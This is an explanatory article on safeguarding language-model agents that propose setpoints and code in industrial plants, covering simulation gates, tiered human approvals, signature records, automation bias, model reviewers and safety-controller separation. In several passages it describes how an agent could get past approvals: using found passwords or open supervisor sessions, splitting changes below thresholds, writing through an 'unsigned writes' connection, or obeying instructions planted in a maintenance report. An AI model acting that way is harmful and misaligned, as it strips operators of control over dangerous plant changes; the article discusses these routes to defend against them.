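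Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, put a language-model agent in charge of each control loop but keep the selectors. Each agent is responsible for one variable, and an orchestrator uses the selector logic to resolve every conflict in the same way, whatever the models propose. They tested the design on a simulated dairy-barn ventilation system over four days of mixed weather. The agents used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model running offline on one consumer graphics card, and acted every five minutes. Each decision came with a written reason for the logbook.

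The selectors are a mature part of the design. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) describes this style of control as a simple and robust way to handle changing and conflicting limits, which academics had thought only model-based controllers could do effectively. Nogueira and Skogestad also tested a version in which a second language model, based on Claude, is the orchestrator. The version with fixed rules is the better choice for operators who want conflicts settled the same way every time.

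A selector chooses between conflicting values but doesn't check whether they are correct. If the agent for the pressure loop wrongly outputs 90% and the other loop outputs 60%, a minimum selector passes on 60% and no longer enforces the pressure limit. Agents could therefore control comfort, cost or product quality while conventional control runs the loops that enforce limits, so that the selector always receives at least one value that no model produced.

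### Simulating a change before making it

Unlike a range or a diagram, a simulation can show what a change would do to the process over the next minutes or hours. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes an agent that uses simulation in this way. The model proposes an action, a simulation tests it, and a validator compares the result with the limits. If the action fails, the model receives an explanation and tries again. After a fixed number of failures, control passes to a cautious preset policy or to a person.

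Their first experiment tested recovery from a fault. Each of 180 randomly generated diagrams listed a plant's operating states and the permitted moves between them, and the model had to find a route from the faulty state to normal operation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini found a valid route every time within five retries, and on the first attempt in 70 to 100% of cases, depending on diagram size. A small Llama model solved only 30% of the largest diagrams even with retries, often because it repeated a route the validator had just rejected. Validation was easy in this test because the diagram contained every permitted move. An ordinary route-finding algorithm would also have solved every diagram.

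The second experiment used two small heaters, with a fan cooling one of them. The model had to keep their average temperature at a target. Vyas and Mercangöz call the result similar to a conventional controller's. With GPT-3.5, the average error was about a third larger than the conventional controller's on the real heaters and three times as large in simulation. The four other models they simulated, including GPT-4o, did worse.

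The experiment also showed why the simulation has to be conventional software. When a language model calculated the heating itself, its prediction was 0.09 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. In one case it left out the heat lost to the room.

On the real heaters, a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The heaters kept running meanwhile, so the readings no longer matched the feedback the model was working on, which led to more retries. The result of a check should therefore expire, and the gate should check again if the plant's state has changed.

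In the general design, control passes to a safe policy or a person after the last failed attempt. In the heater experiment, the software instead applied the best action it had so far, even though no action had passed the checks. A plant should make sure that its own system hands over control.

Detailed explanations helped the models correct themselves, but an attacker who has taken over an agent could use them to learn the plant's limits. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* describes feedback that tells a requester the progress of a request without revealing how the plant works inside. A plant can compromise by explaining errors in a request's format, answering other errors only with "refused", and allowing few retries.

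### New program code

A range check doesn't work for new control logic, because there is no single value to compare with the allowed range. Engineers can use three other checks, which find different mistakes. A compiler finds code that breaks the rules of the programming language. Simulation runs the program and finds wrong behaviour in the situations tested. Formal verification checks whether the program could break a stated requirement in any situation.

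*PLCverif* (2022) describes a tool for formal verification. The tool translates a controller program into a mathematical model of its possible steps, adds a requirement such as "the heater is never on while the pump is off", and removes the parts of the program that can't affect the answer. Then it checks whether any sequence of inputs could violate the requirement. This check would find a missing "not" in an interlock that no test run exercised, but it would miss a mistake in a function that has no written requirement.

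*SemaPLC*, an open-source agent that writes controller programs, may report a task as complete only when logged external checks of the specification, the compilation and the behaviour on a running controller environment confirm it. On 117 tasks that each required one self-contained block of code, the average pass rate across seven models was 72.6%.

On 65 harder tasks, the code had to work inside an existing project. The researchers ran each program and compared its behaviour with that of a reference program. *SemaPLC* scored 52.2 for behaviour, against 22.4 to 31.4 for the other methods. When the researchers judged the code without running it, all the methods scored within 10 points of each other. A reviewer who only reads generated code could therefore easily miss faulty behaviour. Even code from *SemaPLC* would need careful review before an engineer could load it.

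### Errors that nobody foresaw

A weakness of all these checks is that their rules block only what somebody thought to forbid. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how much this matters.

Rosenthal simulated a distillation column, which separates two liquids. Every five minutes, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed purity targets for the top and bottom products, and a conventional controller worked towards them. Before a proposal took effect, an automatic gate copied the column's current state, simulated the next 30 minutes and tested the result against nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuators. If the simulated column broke a limit, the gate kept the last target it had accepted.

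At one operating point, the model failed in a way these limits were not designed to catch. After a 20% increase in the feed, the products drifted from their specification. In 6 of 10 runs without the gate, the model took the drifted purity as its new target, then did so again five minutes later. In one run, the bottom product was heading toward containing 69% of liquid that should have left at the top, against a specification of 1%. The gate still allowed the early steps of the drift, because each appeared harmless over the next 30 minutes. It intervened only when the impurity approached its 3% limit.

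The gate still reduced the accumulated error in a bad run (the 95th percentile) from 11.5 to 0.77, but it could not bring the column back to its specification. The last accepted target had drifted too, and when the model proposed returning to the specification, the simulation violated a limit and the gate rejected the change. Adding one line to the prompt stopped the drift in all ten runs. This is an easy improvement, but a prompt cannot guarantee that the drift will stop. A gate could also compare each new target with the original specification, which would have shown the drift from the beginning.

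Rosenthal's plant was a simulation, so the gate's copy followed the same equations as the plant. With a real column, the copy would be somewhat wrong, and the gate would miss more violations or refuse more changes. Rosenthal reports that the gate caught 100% of violations, but notes that this is true by definition, because the study used the gate's own simulation to determine what counted as a violation. Schall's perfect score has the same limitation.

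The usual reply is that engineers don't have to foresee the agent's errors if the gate permits only safe setpoints. They can then rely on their knowledge of the plant without having to understand the model. A wrong setpoint would still be safe, whether it came from a lost minus sign or from a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, put a similar argument in mathematical form. Let δ be the difference between the value the model chose and the right one. If the conventional controller's output never changes by more than L units for each unit of that difference, then

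change in the controller's output ≤ L × |δ|

Du and Chan assume only that large errors are improbable. A gate gives a stronger guarantee because it limits their size. If the gate allows only values from 70 to 90 °C, the error δ can't exceed 20 degrees. If the heater's power changes by 3 percentage points per degree, the error changes the power by at most 60 points. Engineers can then use ordinary methods to check whether the vessel stays safe with that change. Du and Chan call their argument a design template rather than a theorem, and they name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

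For the heated vessel, the reply works if the limits change with the recipe step. The range of 70 to 90 covers every step, but in the minutes before the sensitive ingredient goes in, the gate could permit only 65 to 80. The wrong-sign write to 90 then fails the range check, and the gate needs no information about what the operator meant. However, somebody has to work out 800 ranges if there are 40 variables and 20 recipe steps. The gate also needs a reliable signal of which step the vessel has reached.

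Combinations of values are harder to check than single values. Some may be dangerous even though each value is safe alone, such as a higher feed rate with reduced cooling. Ten variables that can each be at their lowest or highest limit have 1,024 combinations of those limits. A plant can reduce the number of combinations to check by letting the agent hold only one or two variables away from their normal values at a time.

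Narrow limits also stop correct operation. In Rosenthal's tests, 99% purity was both the target and the upper limit for the top product. The conventional controller normally overshot the target by a few hundredths of a percentage point or less, and the gate counted this as a violation. This caused 534 of the gate's 590 refusals. At one operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first proposal, which was the specification itself. In 221 cases, the gate refused the specification and substituted an identical value.

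Rosenthal counts 318 other refusals as useful, because the gate replaced a worse target with the specification. The overlap of target and limit caused all but 56 of the 590 refusals, so it must have caused at least 262 of these 318. In those cases the gate would probably have refused a perfect proposal as well. Operators who see so many pointless refusals will want to widen the limits or bypass the gate, just as they want to raise the limit on an alarm that keeps sounding. Engineers should therefore leave a margin between the normal values and the limits, and test the gate on ordinary production before they connect an agent to it.

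Small ranges also don't stop a permitted value from reaching the wrong vessel. If vessel 5 gets the 70 °C meant for vessel 3, well-chosen limits keep vessel 5 safe, though its batch may be lost. But vessel 3 may not be ready for its next ingredient, so the plant-state check for adding that ingredient has to use vessel 3's measured temperature, regardless of what the agent has reported.

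## Approval by operators, supervisors and safety officers

A gate can refuse a setpoint of 90 °C if an engineer has limited the recipe step to 65–80 °C. It has no rule for a solvent smell the operator noticed a minute ago or a maintenance crew about to open vessel 5. People on site may know about these, so a plant can require an approval, which is a named person's recorded consent to one specified change before it takes effect. Approvals take time, though, and people who give many of them stop reading the requests, so a plant has to decide which writes need approval.

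### Five tiers

The example scheme below, for the heated vessel, combines practices from research facilities, batch plants and drug factories. The last column shows which parts have a precedent.

| Tier | Who consents | Example | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A setpoint within 2 °C of the last value a person approved | Research facilities let agents adapt within approved bounds; the 2 °C is invented |
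| 2 | The operator | A setpoint of 70 °C instead of 80 °C | Operators at research facilities confirm an agent's writes |
| 3 | A supervisor | A setpoint of 62 °C, just below the recipe step's range | Batch software demands a signature outside set limits; giving it to the supervisor is an assumption |
| 4 | A supervisor and a safety officer | An alarm limit of 97 °C instead of 95 °C | Drug factories use a supervisor and a quality officer; the safety officer is an assumption |
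| 5 | The agent has no access | Trip limits and interlock bypasses | None; it follows from the harm that a bypass can do |

The lowest two tiers resemble the advice in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which draws on agents already in use at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in Illinois. The paper recommends that the agent's software be able to stop and ask the operator before any call that changes an instrument's state or is irreversible. It also recommends building operating limits into the tools, capping how fast the agent can send commands, and letting an operator take over at any moment.

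The 2 °C limit in tier 1 is measured from the last value a person approved. If it were measured from the current value, the agent could cool the vessel from 80 to 70 °C in five writes without anyone's approval.

The same variable can fall into different tiers depending on its value. Rockwell Automation's batch software can require a signature when a parameter goes outside its limits during a batch, according to the company's *How electronic signatures work*. The limits come from the equipment's settings by default, but an engineer can change them for a particular recipe. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, changing a controller setpoint to a value outside the bounding values on file requires the same formal change package as changing the software.

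For the vessel, the gate would then require only the operator's consent for writes between 65 and 80 °C, but a supervisor's signature for writes between 60 and 65 °C. It would reject any write outside 60 to 80 °C, regardless of who had signed it.

### Which parameters are critical, and who may reclassify them

Drug factories call a variable a critical process parameter if it can directly affect a patient's health, according to *Globalization. What's next?*, from a software vendor's Information Unlimited Magazine. The classification depends on the harm a wrong value can do, so two setpoints of 80 °C can be classified differently. It hardly matters if a tank of washing water is 5 °C too cold, but the same error in a pasteuriser may leave live bacteria in the product, even though it injures nobody in the factory.

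Where the danger is mainly to workers, the hazard study supplies most of the answer. For each variable within the agent's reach, the team could ask:

1. Does the value belong to an alarm, an interlock or a trip? If so, it is critical, because an error weakens the protection without any visible effect.
2. What would happen at the worst value the controller accepts, if nobody noticed for a whole shift?
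3. Would an operator see the error early enough to reverse it?
4. Which other values are safe only while this one stays where it is?

The worst value the controller accepts matters more than the usual one because an agent can send it even if no operator would. If the controller accepts anything up to 200 °C, the vessel's setpoint is critical. If the controller's program limits the setpoint to between 65 and 80 °C during this step, a wrong value will probably spoil a batch at most, and the operator's consent may be enough. This lower classification depends entirely on the program's limits, so anyone who widens them has to classify the setpoint again.

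Moving a parameter to a lower approval tier removes a signature from every future change to it, so the move should require at least as many signatures as a single change does. The agent should have no write access to the list of tiers, and a supervisor shouldn't be able to edit it alone, because the extra signature slows the supervisor down. A workable rule might let any operator move a parameter up immediately, but require both the process engineer and the safety officer to approve a move down, under the plant's management-of-change procedure.

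A parameter can also change class when someone moves it to a different permission group. AVEVA, an industrial-software company, describes a product in which users hold editing rights for groups of parameters, and the software refuses an edit from anyone without rights to the group. If someone moves an alarm limit into a group that every operator may edit, every operator can then change that limit, even though neither the users' rights nor the limit's value has changed. A review of access rights should therefore cover the parameters in each group as well as the list of users.

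### Dual approval and supervisor override in IEC 62443

SR 2.1 of IEC 62443-3-3, the part of the security series that covers whole control systems, requires the system to check that each user has permission for the action requested. Four enhancements extend this check to software and devices as users and add permissions by role, supervisor override and dual approval.

IEC 62443-4-2 has a matching requirement for individual components, CR 2.1. In the 2018 edition from ISA, the International Society of Automation, components must "support dual approval when action can result in serious impact on the industrial process". The standard gives the example of a change to the setpoint of a critical process, which an agent might propose.

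The requirement is weaker than it looks. A component only has to support dual approval, and the plant decides whether to switch it on. The enhancement also applies only at security level 4, the level for highly motivated attackers with extensive resources and skills in industrial control, whereas supervisor override starts at level 3. A plant that aims for level 2 or 3 can therefore meet this requirement with equipment that doesn't support a second approval. For an agent's changes, the damage a wrong value could do is a better basis for requiring dual approval than an attacker's skill, because an agent can leave out a minus sign without any attacker being involved.

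ISA advises against dual approval when an immediate response is needed to protect people, as in an emergency shutdown. Anyone on shift should be able to stop the process alone, while an agent's proposal to restart it can wait until two people approve it.

A supervisor override widens an operator's permissions for a set time or a set sequence of events, so that the operator can react to an unusual condition without logging off and on again. At Bayer's plant, a supervisor's logon stayed open throughout a start-up, which amounted to an uncontrolled override. A ten-minute limit and a record of each use would make such an override much safer. But if an agent works inside the operator's session, the override widens the agent's permissions too.

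ISA also notes that a system administrator doesn't need an operator's privileges. For the tiers, the person who edits the list therefore doesn't need to be able to approve a write.

Buyers should check each product for supervisor override and dual approval. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a conformity table for a supervisory control system, rates both as "Fail". The European text may also change, as ELOT's draft amendment *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026) lists a modification of CR 2.1.

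### Writes that need a second person's credentials

CIMPLICITY, a program for operator screens, has a setting called "perform and verify" that requires two people to sign for a change, according to GE. When someone changes a value, a window shows the variable's name, its current value, the new value and when it was last set. The performer and a verifier each enter a user name and password and can add a comment. If both logins are valid and have the required privileges, the software writes the value and logs the signatures. Otherwise the value stays as it was.

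The window is a good start for approving an agent's writes because it shows the current value beside the new one. An operator who wanted 70 °C has a fair chance of noticing "current 80, new 90". It doesn't show the recipe step, the measured temperature or the reason for the change, so a verifier who wasn't there for the request would have to ask.

Some products also check that the two signers differ. AVEVA's software returns an error if the same user tries to sign as both "Done By" and "Check By". This stops one account from signing twice, but a person who knows a colleague's password could still provide both signatures.

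Pharmaceutical plants can have stricter approval rules. In Information Unlimited Magazine's example, when an operator wants to change a critical parameter, the software shows that a supervisor has to make the change. A third person, from quality assurance, may then have to verify it. Each person enters their credentials and a comment, and the software records every step in an audit trail. The third signature is useful because the person giving it isn't responsible for the day's output. A safety officer who reports to the production manager would lack that independence.

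GE's documentation also describes a setting called "unsigned writes", which lets CIMPLICITY accept writes from third-party services without valid credentials while operator screens still require signatures. An agent connected as a third-party service could then change a value that operators can change only with two signatures. Operators would have no reason to suspect this, because they would still see the signature window whenever they changed the value themselves. An engineer can test for the problem by sending a harmless write through the agent's connection and checking whether the software requires a signature.

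### A programming assistant with four levels of access

Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, apply graduated consent to control programs. They work at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and their assistant writes code for Mitsubishi controllers. It has four levels:

1. **Advice.** The model answers in text and calls no tool.
2. **Code.** The model writes a program when the engineer asks for one, and the program appears in the chat.
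3. **Compilation.** The engineer starts the compiler and receives its error messages.
4. **Deployment.** The engineer explicitly confirms that the program should go to the controller.

Kersting and Benndorf tried the assistant on a demonstration plant that pushes chrome, red and black metal discs onto a conveyor belt, adds inserts to some of them and sorts them into boxes. An engineer first loads the plant's list of inputs and outputs, its variable names, its hardware settings and its existing programs. When the engineer asked for blue discs, the assistant could answer that the plant had none. The lists weren't sufficient, so they also had to explain to the model where the magazines stood and in which order the discs passed the actuators.

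The levels separate questions from actions well, so an engineer can ask about an interlock without any risk that the answer ends up in the controller. But they are based only on the kind of action, not on what it affects, so a new sorting sequence and a changed interlock both need one engineer's confirmation at level 4. A plant using the levels would also have to classify the code by what it affects.

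The engineer also has little evidence on which to base an approval. In the published example, the engineer deploys a program after it compiles successfully, which shows only that the code is valid. Kersting and Benndorf write that judging whether it works requires hardware tests or expert review. In the same step, the engineer chooses to clear latches and variable status in the controller, so one confirmation covers both the new program and the erased values. On a larger plant, an approval should list those values. The published work covers a single plant and does not yet include a quantitative evaluation.

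### Osprey at the Advanced Light Source

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes agent software that operators use on a running machine, the Advanced Light Source in California, a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. The model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, instead of choosing each tool call after seeing the previous result. The operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps. At the Advanced Light Source, a person must explicitly approve every step that controls the machine.

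In one request, the operator asked the model to move each of the accelerator's insertion devices (magnet assemblies with an adjustable gap) from its widest gap to its narrowest and back, at 30 positions, while measuring the beam size. The model looked up the gaps of the previous three days, wrote a measurement script using that range and ran it. Hellert and colleagues estimate that an expert would need a couple of hours to do this by hand.

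A script like this makes about 60 position changes per device, and the operator approves them all at once by reading code. To check the script properly, the operator would need to confirm that it uses the right variables (the facility has more than 10,000) and a safe range, and work out what happens if a measurement fails halfway. That could take much of the time the agent saved, whereas a glance at the plan takes a minute. Hellert and colleagues don't report how long operators spent on reviews or how many plans they rejected, so it's hard to tell whether operators usually check plans properly or only glance at them.

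Software could do part of the review. The approval screen could show the lowest and highest values the script may write, the number of writes and the conditions for stopping, and the gate could enforce these limits while the script runs. The operator would then have only a few numbers to judge, and a bug in the script could not take the machine outside these limits.

Osprey can also pause while it waits for an approval and resume later from the software's saved state. The accelerator keeps running during the pause, so after an hour the plan may no longer suit it.

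In the general framework, operators can change how much approval is required during operation by typing commands such as "/planning:on" or "/approval:selective" into the chat. This is convenient for analyses that only read data. For writes to a plant, it would let anyone typing in the chat immediately reclassify every parameter, so the approval setting belongs outside the chat, with the list of tiers.

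### What makes a signature valid

A signature protects the plant only if the change written to the controller is the one the signer saw. A valid approval for the vessel could contain the following.

| Field | Entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Vessel 3, temperature setpoint, with its controller address | A write to vessel 5 |
| Old value | 80 °C, read from the controller | Undoing a change that somebody has made in the meantime |
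| New value | 70 °C | A different number after the signature |
| Plant state | Recipe step 4, vessel full, measured 78 to 82 °C, no maintenance lock | A write to a vessel whose situation has changed |
| Expiry | 10:15 | Use on the next shift |
| Request number | 2208, valid once | A repeated write |
| Signer | Name, role and time | Doubt about who consented |

The gate, not the agent, fills in this record from its own readings. The signer's device then adds a digital signature, a code that no longer matches if even one character of the record is changed. The agent must not have access to the signing key. Immediately before the write, the gate checks the signature and checks that the plant still meets the recorded conditions. It then sends exactly the recorded value and marks the record's number as used.

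The plant state recorded in an approval needs some tolerance. If the approval were valid only at exactly 80.0 °C, it would be void within seconds, and signers would soon ask for a version without the plant-state field. The expiry time depends on how fast the process can change. Five minutes is long for a vessel that can warm by 1 °C per minute, while an hour might be acceptable for a large storage tank.

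A signature on a program or recipe has to cover one exact version. SAP's *Standard XSteps* describes production steps that nobody can edit once the right people have released and approved them. To change a step, a user must copy it and have the copy approved separately. An agent should need a new signature even to correct a comment in an approved script, because otherwise somebody has to judge which corrections are harmless.

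Unlike older signature software, a language model may find yesterday's approval in its input and treat it as still valid. Du and colleagues require that an agent's plan, a remembered approval or the agent's own report of completion never replace the authorisation record or the execution record. In practice, the gate looks up the signature in its own database and ignores anything the agent sends about approvals.

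The signer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. After a sign error, the agent could report "lowering the setpoint to 70 °C as requested" when the value to be written is 90 °C. The approval screen should show the old and new values, the recent temperature trend and the operator's original words, all taken from the controller and the operator's screen. The agent's explanation can appear below them, labeled as such.

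Finally, the agent must not be able to sign approvals. An agent that can operate a browser can click a button marked "approve" and type a password it has found in a file. ISA's standard requires components at security level 3 and above to support multifactor login for human users, and requiring a badge or hardware token as one of the factors would stop the agent from logging in with a password alone. The standard also requires session locks from level 1 for components with a user interface, which help prevent an agent from using a session that a supervisor has left unattended.

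The ordinary audit log may not hold enough to reconstruct what happened. ISA requires an audit record to include at least the time, source, category, type, event number and result, but not the old and new values. Below level 4, a component with a user interface has to be able to establish whether a particular person took an action, but not whether a particular software user did. A plant with an agent needs to record the old and new values and be able to attribute actions to software users from the start.

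### Why people approve wrong changes

IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, an article sponsored by the software company HighByte, describes an assistant that proposes changes covering about 80% of the work of configuring a data pipeline, each of which an operator accepts or rejects. HighByte also has a fully autonomous mode, but its technology chief doesn't think customers are ready for it. The article warns that if you ask a language model the same question a thousand times, at least one answer will be different and probably wrong.

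If an agent proposes 40 writes a day and one in a thousand is wrong, the reviewer would see a wrong one about every 25 days, after roughly a thousand correct ones. Few people would still be comparing old and new values by then. At the 5.6% error rate in Hofmann and colleagues' test, the reviewer would see about two errors a day and have good reason to stay alert. A more accurate agent may therefore make its reviewer less careful, so we can't simply add together the protection that each provides.

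In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, people using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without an aid on the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, participants followed it in about 65% of cases, even though other instruments contradicted it and they knew those instruments were accurate. This was a laboratory task, and experienced plant operators might do better. The task still resembles using an approval screen, where a usually correct system recommends an action and the evidence against it is on another display.

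Adding a second person doesn't necessarily reduce automation bias. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), a follow-up by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews missed unannounced events and followed wrong recommendations just as often. Training about the bias reduced the number of wrong recommendations people followed, but not the number of events they missed.

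Anthropic (2026), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, because they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This can be sensible for code, which a programmer can restore, but not for physical actions that can't be undone, such as adding acid to a tank.

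Time pressure makes careful reading even less likely. If an operator gets 40 requests in an eight-hour shift and each needs three minutes of review, the approvals take two hours, which the operator doesn't have. The production line may also be stopped while a request waits. A request that nobody answers should expire without changing any parameter. This is safe only if nothing urgent depends on the agent, so the conventional control system must still handle fast reactions such as opening a cooling valve.

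Other failures come from how the software divides the work:

- **Split changes.** If a change of more than 5 °C needs a supervisor, two changes of 4 °C need only the operator. An agent can arrive at this without any intent to deceive, simply because the gate refused 8 °C and accepted 4. Counting from the last value the supervisor signed closes the gap.
- **Split knowledge.** Two supervisors can each sign half of a dangerous combination, such as a higher feed rate and reduced cooling. The approval screen has to show other pending and recent changes to the same vessel.
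- **Bulk signatures.** GE's *Modify the Value of an Electronic Signature Autolog Variable* describes a "Sign Later" button with which a user changes several values and then signs for all of them at once. If the user goes to another page before signing, all the values revert. Somebody who wants to look something up elsewhere in the application first therefore loses the edits, which is a small but real incentive to sign straight away.

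A second signer adds less protection when both signers read the same summary, a particular problem with agents because the agent usually writes it. Suppose that the summary completely hides the error in one wrong change out of ten, and that each signer independently misses one in ten of the remaining errors. One signer then misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of wrong changes, and two signers miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 11%. If the signers did not share a summary and each independently missed one error in ten, the two together would miss 1%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how better evidence can catch more errors than another signer.

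Giving signers different tasks can make them more independent. The operator could type the value they expect before the approval screen shows the proposed one. If the current value is 80, an operator who asked for "10 less" would type 70, and the gate would reject the agent's 90. The second signer could start with the process trend and the design limits, without seeing whether the first has signed.

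With this method, an operator who types 70 to approve a setpoint change does as much work as typing it at the panel. Careful approval therefore saves the operator no work on a single familiar setpoint, and the agent is useful for such a change only if the plant accepts careless approval or puts the change in tier 1. In tiers 2 to 4, the agent is useful when it prepares something that takes longer to work out than to check, such as which of several hundred variables explains a fault.

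### A language model as safety officer

Because people tire and lose attention, a plant might want a second language model to review the first one's proposals. This is easy to build. Du and colleagues describe how an open-source agent program can pass one agent's output to another, including from a generator to a reviewer.

Using a model to review requests has several advantages. It can read all 40 requests a day, including any made at 3 a.m., and its thousandth review need not be less careful than its first. It can compare the operator's words with the proposed value, which would catch many missing minus signs, and search a 300-page procedure for a warning that no supervisor remembers. A fixed rule can make only the checks that somebody has written into it.

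However, two models may make the same mistake. In Hofmann and colleagues' test, one command misled three of the five models. If errors were independent, the three models' overall failure rates imply that all three would fail on a given command about 4 times in 10,000, or 0.02 times in a run of 50. A single case picked out afterwards from a small test is weak evidence, but it suggests that an ambiguous command can mislead several models at once, and a reviewer matters most for such commands.

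The risk of an attack is a stronger objection to using a second model as the reviewer. If both models read the same maintenance report, an instruction planted in it can manipulate both. A tired supervisor may overlook the planted text but is unlikely to obey it.

A human signer can go to the vessel, refuse to sign, and answer for the decision later. A model's output is another piece of software evidence, and recording it as the safety officer's signature would make it look as if someone had taken responsibility when nobody had.

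The arguments on both sides are consistent with letting the second model object to a request but not approve it. An objection stops the request or moves it up a tier. If the second model agrees, the same people still have to sign. It should come from a different developer than the first model, and receive the operator's original words and live readings instead of the first model's summary. If it wrongly objects to one request in twenty, a plant with 40 requests a day will have two false alarms a day.

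Even this could make the human signers less careful, once they know that a model has already checked the request. Hiding the model's agreement from the approval screen helps only a little, because people soon learn that a request without an objection has passed the check. This problem doesn't arise in tier 1, where nobody reviews writes in advance, so a model that stops even a few of the wrong ones is better than no reviewer.

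## Parameters of safety controllers

A wrong trip limit weakens the safeguard meant to catch other errors, such as a wrong setpoint. Safety standards therefore set different rules for writing to a safety controller than for writing to the basic control system. Nearly all of these rules were written before language models existed, on the assumption that a trained person makes the change.

### What a wrong trip limit does

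The vessel's trip shuts off the heater at 110 °C. Suppose that heat stored in the steel then raises the temperature another 6 °C, and that the contents become dangerous at 118 °C. With the correct limit, the temperature peaks at 116 °C. With a limit of 113 °C, the trip still works as programmed, but it acts too late and the temperature peaks at 119 °C.

An ordinary test might not reveal an incorrect temperature limit. If a technician feeds in a rising test signal and the heater shuts off at 113 °C, the input, the logic and the heater's switch have all worked. The technician finds the mistake only by comparing 113 °C with the limit in the safety system's specification, so the agent must not be able to edit the specification.

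Letting an agent write both setpoints and trip limits also means that one mistake can affect both a setpoint and the trip that should guard against it. Suppose the agent gets one write in a thousand wrong. If its errors are independent, the setpoint and the trip limit are both wrong in one in a million pairs of writes. But the errors can share a cause. An agent told that vessel 3 now runs 10 degrees hotter might misunderstand and raise the setpoint, the alarm limit and the trip limit by 10 degrees each. The chance that the setpoint and the trip limit are both wrong is then much closer to one in a thousand.

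### Separate control and safety systems

IEC 61508, like IEC 61511, requires the safety system to be separate from the ordinary control system. If one device performs both ordinary and safety functions, all its hardware and software count as safety-related unless the designer shows that a failure of the ordinary functions can't cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. Adding an agent's interface to a safety controller would therefore create a lot of work.

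Clause 11.2 of IEC 61511 covers the separation of the safety system from the control system. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, explains that compliance involves the sensors, final elements, wiring and logic. It gives five reasons for separation: it reduces failures that affect both systems at once, leaves engineers free to change the control system, makes the safety system easier to validate, protects it from unauthorised access, and reduces the analysis needed to show that the whole design is sound. The security aim is to prevent revisions to the control system's functions or data from affecting the safety system. Because an agent revises data continually, a plant that uses one depends on this protection more than most plants do.

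The Association describes four common arrangements. The last column of the table applies them to an agent.

| Arrangement | What the two systems share | What an agent on the control side might reach |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing; even the engineering workstations are separate | Nothing over a network |
| Interfaced | A simple data link between the controllers | The values that the link carries |
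| Integrated | A network, and sometimes an engineering workstation | The safety controller over the network, and its program through the workstation |
| Common | One controller, perhaps one processor | Whatever the controller's internal separation lets through |

In 2017, integrated systems were becoming more prevalent, while common systems were still rare. The shared workstation is the weak point when an agent is used. The 61508 Association writes that such a workstation would normally have access protection "to prevent inadvertent changes" to the safety system. This protection helps when an engineer opens the wrong project, but it helps less against an agent that can operate the workstation's screen and finds a safety engineer's session open. The Association mentions separate workstations as an option, which would be safer if the agent were only on the control side.

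It also warns that in integrated and common systems the same person or team may engineer and maintain both sides, and recommends separate teams, documents and test procedures. An engineering agent that writes code for both projects would undo much of this separation, even if a different engineer supervised it on each project.

### Write protection and the Triton attack

The 2003 text of IEC 61511 requires that the operator interface be unable to change the safety program, but it allows some writes from the basic control system. If the safety system needs information from the basic control system, the text recommends equipment that permits writes only to specific safety variables. The plant should also confirm that the safety system received the right selection and that the selection does not compromise the safety function.

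A controller can be locked against parameter changes even by users who have the right to make them. In *Restrict SIS Online Changes*, a thread on a forum for Emerson's automation products, a user named Manuel asked how to stop even the safety engineer from changing a trip point while the DeltaV safety system was running. The reply described a feature of version 14 that, once enabled, requires anyone changing certain parameters online, such as a trip limit, to unlock the controller first. This would stop an agent with a safety engineer's account from changing those parameters online, unless the agent could also unlock the controller.

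In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached an engineering workstation for the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. These controllers are locked by a physical key switch and accept a new program when the key is in the "program" position. Someone had left the key in that position during normal operation, which let the intruders load their own software. In August, some controllers detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and shut the plant down safely, which led investigators to the intrusion. The security company FireEye made the case public that December.

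The key position had no effect on production, so nothing in the process would have prompted anyone to turn it back. A plant can raise an alarm whenever a safety controller is ready to accept changes, and require somebody to account for the key at the end of each shift. The alarm matters even without an attacker if there is an agent on the network, because an agent that is refused on one route and tries another might find a controller that accepts changes within minutes.

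On some safety controllers, a key switch position that blocks new programs may still allow writes to individual variables. Engineers should therefore try a harmless write to each kind of safety parameter in every key position.

### Bypasses and forced values

Technicians need to bypass parts of a safety system, for instance to replace a sensor without stopping the plant. Schneider Electric distinguishes two kinds of bypass. In a hardwired bypass, technicians turn dedicated switches connected to the safety system's inputs, or disconnect the sensor electrically. In a software-initiated bypass, someone sends a command from an operator screen, the basic control system or an engineering tool. An agent could send this command, though it can't turn a physical switch.

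The 2003 text of IEC 61511 requires key locks or passwords on bypass switches, and an alarm or a procedure that alerts the operator to any bypass. A password is weaker than a key lock where an agent works on the same computers, because the agent might find the password in a file. A plant can combine both methods so that a software bypass command works only while a person on site holds a key switch in the "enable" position, and is cancelled when the person releases the switch.

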